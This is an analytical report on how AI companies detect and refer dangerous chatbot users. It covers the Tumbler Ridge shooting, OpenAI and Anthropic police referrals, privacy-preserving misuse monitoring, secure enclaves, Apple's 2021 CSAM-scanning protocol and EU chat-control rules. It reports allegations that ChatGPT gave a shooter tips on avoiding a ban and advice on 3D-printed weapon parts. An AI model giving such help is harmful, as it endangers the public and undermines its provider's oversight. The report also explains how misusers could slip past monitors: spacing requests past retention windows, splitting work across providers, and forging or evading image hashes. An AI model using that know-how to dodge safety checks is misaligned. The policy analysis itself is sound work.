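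In June 2025 she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether she had broken the rules. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing the Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated calling the police. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* reports that some urged the company to call, but its leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account.

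OpenAI explained that the conversations did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It also said it tries not to refer people to police too readily, because an unannounced visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

Detection therefore worked in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. Software flagged one teenager among hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI employees examined her account. But they disagreed about what her words meant, much as outside experts later disagreed about Anthropic's biology cases.

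It is uncertain whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police already knew her from several visits to the home over mental health concerns, and had temporarily removed firearms. They would have learned about the violent scenarios from an OpenAI report, and might then have handled her access to guns differently or just made one more visit.

Detection did fail after the ban. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the police released the attacker's name.

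The Tumbler Ridge shooter's later conversations with ChatGPT may have been more alarming. In September 2026, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had given her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes further allegations that ChatGPT advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. These exchanges were presumably on her second account, since OpenAI had closed the first.

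If so, linking the new account to the banned one might have mattered as much as a different decision in June, and critics of privacy-preserving monitoring can't treat the case purely as a failure to act on what people had read. Software can link the accounts without showing staff any more conversations.

### Lawsuits and looser criteria

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and left the meeting disappointed. The justice minister threatened legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

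Two days later, O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria several months earlier, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. She said the company now recognised that violence might be imminent even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the revised criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. She made that judgement with hindsight, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes had taken effect. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

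British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to warn the police. That month the province's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June over harms that included a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, as Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports.

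The Tumbler Ridge case also came up in Britain, at a public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, testified that legal experts at the company make the judgement calls on referrals and that the process had improved since the attack. The inquiry also saw a list of more than 30 mass-casualty cases in which attackers had used AI for help, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. We can't tell whether Tumbler Ridge is typical without knowing how many of those attackers a company had flagged beforehand.

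Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that AI companies should be more open about what they do rather than call the police more often. His concern about police reporting has some force, because the lawsuits over these shootings penalise a company for failing to report a killer but give it no matching reason to avoid reporting someone harmless.

### How many people OpenAI refers

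OpenAI appears to be reporting far more people. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, the Journal wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI usually reported 15 to 30 cases a year, and that staff at one meeting pushed for more while the legal team argued for users' privacy. OpenAI then announced more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. If both figures count the same thing, the annual rate had risen at least 25-fold.

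Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the newer figure comes from OpenAI and has no breakdown. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave no baseline. The increase could come from looser criteria, better detection, more dangerous users or fear of lawsuits. The total doesn't show how many referrals led the police to a real plan. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be more useful if it included the outcomes of referrals.

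Two other published figures are easy to confuse with these. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for data in the first half of 2026, but those came from governments. It also lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the same six months. Those reports can often rest on the material itself, which is illegal to possess, whereas a reviewer deciding whether to report a violent conversation has to judge what the user will do.

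Anthropic publishes less. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police and does not count referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

### When a company did call the police

The best example of a referral that may have prevented a killing came in May 2026, when OpenAI alerted the FBI to a 25-year-old ChatGPT user in Palm Beach County, Florida. Over about two months, the man had described an escalating plan to murder his former girlfriend and kill himself. He claimed to have bought weapons and explained how he tracked her movements.

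Detectives found details in the chats that matched anonymous messages she had kept. He pleaded guilty in August to written threats, aggravated stalking and a related communications offence, according to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026). A judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and gave him eight years of probation, with two years on an ankle monitor. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, but his harassment outside the chatbot is good evidence that it was more than a fantasy. His messages had been accumulating for about two months by the time of the referral.

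Anthropic's referrals in the following months had more mixed results:

| Threat written to Claude | What the police did | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| August 14: a San Francisco man claimed to have bought a rifle and threatened Anthropic's chief executive | Received a report four days later | No arrest or charge by early September |
| September 26: a Florida woman wrote that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office | Arrested her at home | Felony charge; arraignment set for November 2 |
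| November 24: a South Korean man threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Searched his flat on December 2 and found no explosives | Not booked; possible charges under review |

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI* (2026) describes all three cases and notes that none began with a government request. San Antonio police also arrested a 22-year-old man over messages to an Anthropic chatbot on August 11 about shooting at a nearby elementary school. The FBI had alerted the police, but Tom's Hardware doesn't say whether the FBI had heard from Anthropic.

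The Florida arrest report gives the clearest account of how such a referral works. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and they went to a human review team because of their severity. The team then contacted the police. Anthropic has not confirmed this account. A message the next morning had mentioned a new gun and a "last chance", according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private* (2026).

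The woman told deputies that she used Claude as a diary and reportedly denied intending an attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026) reports that she faces up to 15 years in prison. When Tom's Hardware checked the court records, the charge was pending and she had a public defender.

The Florida law may not apply to her case. It covers threats sent in a way that lets another person see them, and she may argue that she was writing to a machine. South Korean police had a similar doubt about the man in their case, who said he had been swearing at Claude "as a joke" because its answers annoyed him.

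These referrals show that a company can connect a private conversation to a person and get the police to visit that person within days. They are much weaker evidence that the company has stopped an attack. The South Korean police found no danger, and no published evidence shows that the Florida woman had begun preparing an attack. Two of the three threats were aimed at Anthropic or its chief executive, which gave the company an unusually direct interest in reporting them.

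### Whether detection or the decision was the weak point

Critics of privacy-preserving monitoring can cite Palm Beach, where access to a man's conversations led the police to him while his former girlfriend was still alive. In Tumbler Ridge, people examined a teenager's account and eight victims still died, which supports the defenders. The cases differ partly in what the users wrote. The man in Florida named a victim and described weapons and surveillance, while the teenager, as far as OpenAI's reviewers could see in June, had described violence without a plan.

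In both the Tumbler Ridge case and the Florida threat case, software flagged the user and people decided what to do, so neither case shows that people are better than software at finding dangerous users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains this division of labour by saying that automated systems may pick up signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. The case for human review is stronger for deciding how to respond than for detection, because few people would want software alone to send armed officers to someone's home.

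### Standards written for imminent violence

The companies' stated standards determine which flags reach the police, and their wording varies from one document to another:

| Company and source | When it may disclose or refer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, explaining its 2025 decision | An imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others |
| OpenAI, revised referral criteria | An imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not discussed target, means and timing |
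| Anthropic, privacy policy of September 2026 | Disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property |
| Anthropic, policy on government requests | An emergency that may result in imminent physical harm or death |

Anthropic's privacy policy is the broadest of these, since it covers property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. It describes what Anthropic may do with users' data but doesn't commit the company to calling the police. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI* notes that Anthropic has not explained what criteria led it to report the South Korean man.

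Requiring a threat to be imminent suits shootings better than biological weapons. Someone with a gun and a grievance could act the same day, but someone who asks how to grow a pathogen may be months from having anything to release. His conversations could reveal a credible and dangerous plan without describing an imminent attack, and by the time an attack was imminent, he might no longer need the chatbot. OpenAI's revised criteria relax what a user has to disclose, but the company still looks for potential imminent violence. To report a weapon planner early, a company would need a separate standard based on the severity of the possible harm and on steps such as acquiring materials.

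Monitoring would also need conversations that reveal the user's intent. The users in these cases stated their violent thoughts openly, which a careful planner would not do. People who threaten a sheriff's office or describe killing a former partner are also much more common than people planning a mass-casualty weapon.

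## Monitoring without the provider keeping the conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic could report the users in these cases because they had access to what those users wrote. Many business customers refuse to let a supplier keep their conversations. In 2026 both companies had to find a way to offer these customers their strongest models while still looking for misuse that shows up only across a series of requests. Their efforts partly test whether monitoring requires the provider's staff to be able to read conversations.

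### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect with the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), customers could not opt out, even if they used the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic already retained data from consumer subscriptions, so the change mainly affected businesses.

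*Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of the models under the rule, explains that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Anthropic also wanted the data to help it find new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms. It promised not to train models on the data, and it deletes them after the retention period unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them longer.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its data-retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic nevertheless called retention essential in the same report.

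Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to CX Today. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that a bank or law firm had to notify clients and rewrite contracts if it let Anthropic hold sensitive data. These firms mostly accepted that somebody should review suspicious activity, but they objected to Anthropic's staff doing it. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug safety reports, and the firms already had employees cleared to see them.

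Help Net Security also points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days, only for "a meaningful period of time". A patient person could get around any fixed period by spacing out their questions. With a 30-day limit, someone who asked seven revealing questions 31 days apart would need about six months, and the store would never hold two of them at once.

Anthropic partly relented in September. The 30-day rule remains the default, but eligible customers may temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Classifiers still check each of their requests in real time. Some firms could therefore use these models for nearly three months without the safeguard Anthropic had called essential in August. Anthropic may have thought established firms posed little risk, or that losing their business would cost too much.

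### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's alternative, which it previewed on August 19, moves the stored conversations to the customer. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, gives most of the detail. The system works roughly as follows:

1. A classifier checks each exchange and refers some for further examination. A sampling rule selects others.
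2. The system encrypts these exchanges and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copy of them.
4. Software examines related records together and looks for a pattern.
5. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the risk, and the customer receives the full alert.

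Customers can add their own encryption key, so that OpenAI cannot open a record with its key alone. To contest a decision, a customer can choose to show OpenAI the text. In a second version of the system, OpenAI holds the encrypted records on its servers but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. The one general exception is for images that OpenAI's software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps and people review even for customers with zero data retention.

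The first step matters most for catching an isolated planner. The system stores only the exchanges that the classifier or the sampling rule selects, so it can't later link harmless-looking questions that neither selected. If a planner asks 20 such questions, the classifier refers none of them, and the sampling rate is 5%, the chance that the system stores at least two is about 26%. A classifier that referred every question about dangerous pathogens would lead the system to store many more of them. OpenAI can set this first classifier to refer exchanges liberally, because storing an innocent user's exchange does little harm if no person reads it.

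### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own replacement two weeks later, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). More than 100 customers had advised on the design, including members of a security group for large financial firms. Those members wanted to know who would hold the data and the keys, what software could access, and when a person might look.

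Customers still have to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but they do so in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's Jon Turow told Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. The software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological attack capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login credentials. A thief's individual requests can look ordinary, but a change in the pattern of use may reveal the theft.

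When the software finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, this lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but contains no prompts or answers. Anthropic receives an alert but can't open the transcripts. The customer's security team reviews them and reports back. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the stored safety records are in a protected format that even the customer's staff can't read directly. The security team presumably has to find the conversations in the company's own logs.

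| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With the provider | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
| What the system stores | All exchanges | Flagged and sampled exchanges | Prompts and answers |
| What the provider learns from a flag | The full text, if an approved reviewer opens it | Category and severity | An alert and metadata |
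| Who may read the text | A few approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |

Both replacements store each customer's records separately, under separate keys. OpenAI names coordination across accounts as a risk it wants to detect. The software can compare records within a single customer, and a large one may have thousands of users, but OpenAI's preview doesn't explain how the software would compare records from different customers.

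In August the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. Anthropic has since adopted OpenAI's position for these customers. This is some evidence against the critic, because the company that had argued hardest for holding the text now claims it can detect sophisticated misuse without doing so. But Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to change its position, and it still insists that somebody keep the text.

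### What is running, and who has tested it

OpenAI began a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing on September 22. Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers in public beta on November 23, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

Both systems are for organisations. Someone planning misuse alone with a personal ChatGPT or Claude subscription is still subject to the ordinary rules, under which the company can keep his conversations and its staff can review some of them. The new systems would cover him only if he reached a model through an eligible business.

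There is little public evidence about how well this kind of monitoring performs. When OpenAI previewed its system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not yet check the central claim that software finds patterns while nobody at OpenAI reads the text. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* added that the preview left unclear how the system would handle false positives. OpenAI has since issued a technical white paper, which can help experts judge the privacy of the design, but measuring how many misusers the system catches would require a trial.

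Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated Anthropic's system before the beta. Customers can find out whether the alerts are manageable and whether their data stay where they should, but they are unlikely to learn whether the system would catch someone planning a weapon, because they probably have no such users.

Either provider could measure this without reading any customer's text. It could place testers inside a few consenting companies, have them pursue a disguised project, and count how many trigger an alert. Customers could report how many innocent employees their security teams investigated.

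The companies' examples are mostly about hacking. Aleah Houze of OpenAI described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Anthropic cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which AI agents divided up the work and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An operation of that size produces many requests that the system could link. A biologist planning a weapon might make far fewer, so catching hackers would not show that the system could also catch the biologist.

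### Secure hardware and encrypted chat

Encrypting stored records does not protect the text while a model is answering or a monitor is scanning. A secure enclave is meant to protect the text at those times. It is an isolated area of a computer's hardware that decrypts data only inside itself, so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

To show a customer which program it is running, the hardware produces an "attestation", a signed statement containing a digital fingerprint of the program. The customer's computer compares this fingerprint with that of a version the customer trusts, and sends data only if the two match.

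Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that in November OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. The system uses such hardware to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI, even during processing. The same hardware could run a safety monitor. Customers would then not have to rely on a promise that staff won't look at their text, because the attested program would have no way to show it to staff.

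Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that it can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are awkward because a new classifier changes the program's fingerprint. If customers must approve each new version, the company can't respond quickly to a new jailbreak. If they may inspect the classifier before approving it, a customer planning misuse could practise evading it. An attestation shows which program is running, but not how well it recognises a weapons project.

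A fully encrypted chat service can use the same hardware and send no alert to anyone. It can still refuse dangerous requests, since a classifier can run inside the enclave. It could also take earlier conversations into account if the user's device stored them and sent them each time. But nobody but the user would learn of a refused attempt, so nobody could ban or report him, and he could delete his history and start again.

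The only difference between such a service and Private Safety Processing can be a category and a severity rating. But with that signal, each attempt makes an investigation more likely, provided the monitor recognises at least some of them.

### An employee of a customer

Suppose a technician at a drug company uses the company's account to plan a weapon. Both new designs suit this case fairly well because his requests are in one customer's storage and the alert goes to his employer. The employer knows his job and can check what he has ordered and which laboratories he has entered, while an Anthropic reviewer would have only the text.

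This works only if the software flags him within the 30 days, the employer can match a flagged transcript to a person, and the security team understands what it is reading. A team that mostly handles stolen passwords may not recognise a dangerous virology question. The employer may also prefer to dismiss him quietly, which would leave him free to continue with a personal account.

The same design also catches an outsider with stolen credentials, and in that case the customer has a strong reason to act. Whether it protects employees' privacy is less clear, because someone who has asked a workplace chatbot about an illness might rather have a stranger at Anthropic read the question than a colleague.

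### A customer that is itself the misuser

The new designs are weakest when the person misusing the AI runs the business, because the alert then goes to him. The alert gives him no reason to stop, and he learns from it that he needs to disguise his misuse better.

The provider still learns that something is wrong and can close the account. But it has to decide based on a software rating, because it can't read the text and the customer can decline to share it. If OpenAI withdraws zero data retention to investigate, it has to give written notice first, which gives the customer another warning. Under Anthropic's June rule, an approved reviewer could have opened the flagged conversations at once. This is the critic's strongest argument for letting the provider keep the text, although Anthropic's biology investigations showed that reading it may not establish what a scientist intends.

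The customer also controls the storage, so he could prevent the scan by deleting the records or withdrawing his key. If OpenAI checks its index, it should at least be able to tell that records have disappeared.

The main protection is that both companies decide which customers are eligible. An isolated actor would have to pass as an established business, which is much harder than opening a personal account. He might find it easier to become a customer of an eligible company. The scientists' platform reached Claude this way, through a service with zero data retention. Anthropic restricts its temporary waiver to internal applications, but it allows certain products built on Claude to extend the waiver to their own business customers. An alert about one of their users could then go to a company that has never dealt with him.

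### A person who uses several providers

Someone who splits his questions among OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers shows each company only part of the project. Neither new design combines the parts, and neither does the 30-day rule. Human reviewers at each company would also see only part of the project. Any of these methods could catch him only if one part looked suspicious by itself.

Once a company suspects someone, it can warn other companies, as Anthropic did after the chikungunya investigation. Those companies can look for identifiers such as the same payment card or email address, but the suspect can use different ones. They would then need a description of his project detailed enough to recognise it. An investigator who has read the conversations can write one, but a category and a severity rating would fit many unrelated users. The new designs therefore make it harder to follow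 a suspect from one provider to the next, unless the customer agrees to share the text. Warnings also don't help if he splits the work between providers so that every part looks ordinary, because no provider would suspect him.

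## Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on the user's device

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find people who kept images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, while learning almost nothing about anyone else's pictures. It used client-side scanning, which means checking content on the user's device before it is encrypted or uploaded. Apple never launched the system, but it published the cryptography and the reasoning behind the error rate, so it is probably the most fully specified attempt to find rare offenders without reading everyone's content.

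### How the protocol works

The system starts from a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of a picture that stays the same if someone resizes the picture, crops it slightly or turns it black and white. Apple's version, NeuralHash, can recognise a copy of a particular picture but can't judge what a new picture shows. In a security review of the plan, Apple (2021) describes the whole process:

1. Child-safety organisations supply hashes of known abuse images. Apple keeps only those that at least two organisations under different governments have submitted, scrambles them with a secret key, and ships the same scrambled list to every device.
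2. When a user uploads a photo to iCloud, the device computes its hash and compares it with the list in a way that hides the result from the device itself.
3. The device attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo, containing a low-resolution copy.
4. Apple can open the vouchers of matching photos only once the account has passed a threshold of about 30 matches.
5. A second, independent hash checks the opened copies on Apple's servers. Employees then look at them, and if they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house.

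The hidden comparison is a form of private set intersection, a method for finding the items that two parties have in common without revealing the rest. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, build it from points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply such a point by a number, but nobody can feasibly work out the number from the result. Apple picks a secret number α and publishes L = αG, where G is a fixed public point. For each listed hash x, the scrambled list contains αH(x), where H converts a hash into a point. To check a photo with hash y, the device looks up the entry P where y would be, chooses random numbers β and γ, and computes

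Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γL.

The device locks the voucher's outer layer with a key made from S and sends Q to Apple. If the photo is on the list, P equals αH(y), so S equals αQ, and Apple can recover the key because it knows α. If the photo isn't on the list, S looks random to Apple and the voucher stays locked. The device doesn't have α, so it can't tell a real entry from filler or determine whether the photo matched.

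Opening the outer layer gives Apple only one share of a second key, which protects the low-resolution copies. This technique is called threshold secret sharing. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into 1,000 shares with a threshold of ten. Any ten shares are enough to rebuild the secret, but nine reveal nothing about it. Similarly, it takes two points to determine a straight line, because lines in every direction pass through a single point.

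Apple could still have counted the outer layers it opened and learned that someone had, say, 12 matches. To prevent this, the device sometimes sends a dummy voucher that looks like a match but contains a useless share. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) gives the example of an account with 95 apparent matches, 25 real and 70 dummies. Apple can't tell them apart until the number of real matches passes the threshold, when a decoding algorithm can identify the real ones.

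Apple claims in its review that its servers learn nothing about a user's photos below the threshold. The guarantee in the technical paper is slightly weaker, because the server learns which photos are either real matches or dummies, and therefore that all the others are not on the list.

The last step is human review, but employees see only the pictures that matched the list, and only after a user has about 30 matches. No AI company has described a limit this strict on what its reviewers can open.

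### One account in a trillion

Apple claimed the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. With a billion users, that would be about one mistaken flag every thousand years, before the second hash and the human check.

To reach this figure, Apple first compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the list and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography found none. Apple then assumed a much higher error rate of one in a million photos, and a photo library larger than any that existed, and chose a threshold that met its target. It described the margin as two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

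The threshold accounts for nearly all of the accuracy. The table shows how many of a billion innocent accounts the first hash would wrongly flag, assuming each account held 20,000 photos and errors on different photos were independent.

| Matches needed for a flag | Wrongly flagged at the measured error rate | Wrongly flagged at Apple's assumed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 20 million |
| 2 | 180 | 200,000 |
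| 3 | Fewer than 1 | 1,300 |
| 30 | Effectively none | Effectively none |

If a single match were enough to flag an account, the system would flag 0.06% of innocent accounts even at the measured error rate, not far below the 0.1% for the imaginary chatbot monitor discussed earlier. With a threshold of 30 matches, the system would meet the one-in-a-trillion target at the assumed error rate for libraries of up to about six million photos.

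This calculation is weakest in assuming that false matches are independent of one another. People take bursts of nearly identical pictures, and a perceptual hash is designed to give such pictures the same or similar fingerprints. If one photo in a burst of 40 falsely matched, most of the others might too. Open Privacy, which analysed the threshold, also objected that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's test photos and that the hash might not treat all kinds of image alike. The true rate could therefore have been far above one in a trillion, though the second hash and the human reviewers would probably have caught most of the mistakes.

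Apple's review and its *Expanded Protections for Children* give no estimate of how many offenders the system would have caught. The system would have missed anyone who had fewer than 30 listed images, whose images were new, or who turned off iCloud Photos. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered device could hide matches.

### What scrutiny found

Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and made pairs of unrelated images with the same hash. Someone could therefore have tried to frame an innocent person by sending harmless-looking pictures that matched the list. This would have been difficult, because the attacker would have needed hashes from the list, about 30 such pictures in the victim's iCloud library, and pictures that could fool a human reviewer. Apple had also added the second hash to reject pictures altered for this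 purpose, as Educated Guesswork explained in an independent analysis.

Evasion is a more serious problem for detection. An offender who has the hashing software can alter a picture until its hash changes. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) warns that knowledgeable people can evade both hash matching and machine-learning classifiers, and that putting part of the system on users' devices makes it easier to study.

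Critics mainly objected that governments could expand the list of material the system searched for. Abelson and colleagues, who include several pioneers of modern cryptography, called client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". They argued that only policy limited the system to abuse images and that a software update could extend it to text. They wrote that Australia, Britain and the European Union already had laws that let them order companies to redirect existing scanning tools. In more authoritarian countries, the targets could include political activists and domestic rivals.

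Apple planned some safeguards against governments adding other pictures to the list. Craig Federighi, its head of software, promised "multiple levels of auditability" (MacRumors, *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features*, 2021). Organisations under at least two governments had to submit the same picture, so one government could not add a picture through an organisation it controlled. Apple would publish a fingerprint of the list so that users could confirm they all had the same one. Its reviewers would report only child abuse, and it would refuse any request to add other images.

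These protections work well against secretly expanding what the scan looks for, but poorly against a public law that requires it. An auditor could confirm, without seeing the images, that the list contained only what the organisations had submitted. Checking whether the images really showed abuse was left to the reviewers, and a government could openly order Apple to give them new instructions. Apple could then keep its promise to refuse only if it was willing to break the law or leave the country.

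Apple also published favourable assessments by cryptographers. Pinkas, in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, wrote that the protocol solved a very challenging problem while keeping all other photos private. Bellare, in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, pointed out that the naive alternative was to scan every user's photos. Pinkas and Bellare mainly assessed whether the protocol would reveal only matches, while Abelson and colleagues asked who would decide what counted as a match, so both sides could be right.

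Some child-safety advocates thought the design concealed too much from the police. Fairbrother (2021), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Apple's Curate's Egg*, broadly welcomed the plan on behalf of the SafeToNet Foundation but complained that it hid vital information about offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that maintains lists for this kind of matching, defends the technique more generally in *Separating fact from fiction on the technology* by comparing it to anti-virus software. Abelson and colleagues reject the comparison because anti-virus software protects the device's owner, while client-side scanning works against the owner.

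### Withdrawal and lawsuits

Apple postponed the plan within about a month, according to a note dated September 4, 2021 in *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*. It withdrew the plan in December 2022, stating that "children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". It later added that scanning private iCloud data would create new openings for data thieves, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud* (2026). Apple still checks for nudity on devices through Communication Safety, which warns children when it detects nudity. Apple's *Expanded Protections* states that no sign of a detection leaves the device.

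Two people whose childhood abuse had been photographed sued Apple in 2024 on behalf of a proposed class of 2,680 victims. They argued that Apple knew about the images on iCloud and chose not to use widely available tools to find them. In July 2026, federal judge Noël Wise dismissed the case. She ruled that Section 230, a 1996 law, protected Apple from liability for what users stored, and that no federal law required it to search, according to The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*. The victims could not refile, but their lawyers were considering an appeal.

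West Virginia had brought its own case in February 2026, asking a court to make Apple adopt effective detection. The case was still going in July (Maruf and Duffy, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*). The state alleges that Apple filed 267 reports of abuse material in 2023 while Google filed 1.47 million (Maruf, 2026, *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years*). This gap of more than 5,000-fold probably comes mostly from how hard each company looks, although their services differ and reports are not a count of offenders. The state also claims that NeuralHash was far inferior to PhotoDNA, an older Microsoft tool.

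### The European rules on scanning messages

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse. Educated Guesswork's *End-to-End Encryption and the EU's new proposed CSAM Regulation* explains that an order could cover known images, new images and attempts to solicit children. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, it could apply even to end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read messages. Such a service would have needed some form of client-side scanning to comply.

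The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude encrypted messages from these orders. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) thought the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

A temporary exemption from European privacy law allowed voluntary scanning from 2021 until it expired on April 3, 2026. In July the governments restored it until April 2028 but excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. The new version rules out client-side scanning, which the old one had permitted, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*. Companies may report a suspect only after a person has verified the match, so the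 law uses human review to protect people from software errors.

Negotiators have not agreed on a permanent law. In June the governments wanted to let services scan all users voluntarily, while Parliament wanted compulsory scanning of suspects only (Meister 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). A sixth round of talks ended in late September without a deal on private chats (Rudl 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). By late November the talks had stalled. Parliament still insisted on targeted monitoring with a judge's permission (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

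Parliament's position would not help to find an isolated actor, since no judge would have grounds to approve monitoring someone whom nobody suspects.

### Known pictures and new conversations

Apple's protocol tests whether two hashes are equal, so the cryptography can let Apple recover the key only for an exact match and keep everything else encrypted. But someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon writes new sentences that no organisation can list in advance, so a monitor has to classify them by meaning.

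Lists can still help in a few cases. An AI company could match prompts against published jailbreaks. This would catch novices who copy them word for word, but also many curious people. Firms that make DNA to order can compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, even privately. But a list won't catch someone who paraphrases a jailbreak or asks his own question about a pathogen.

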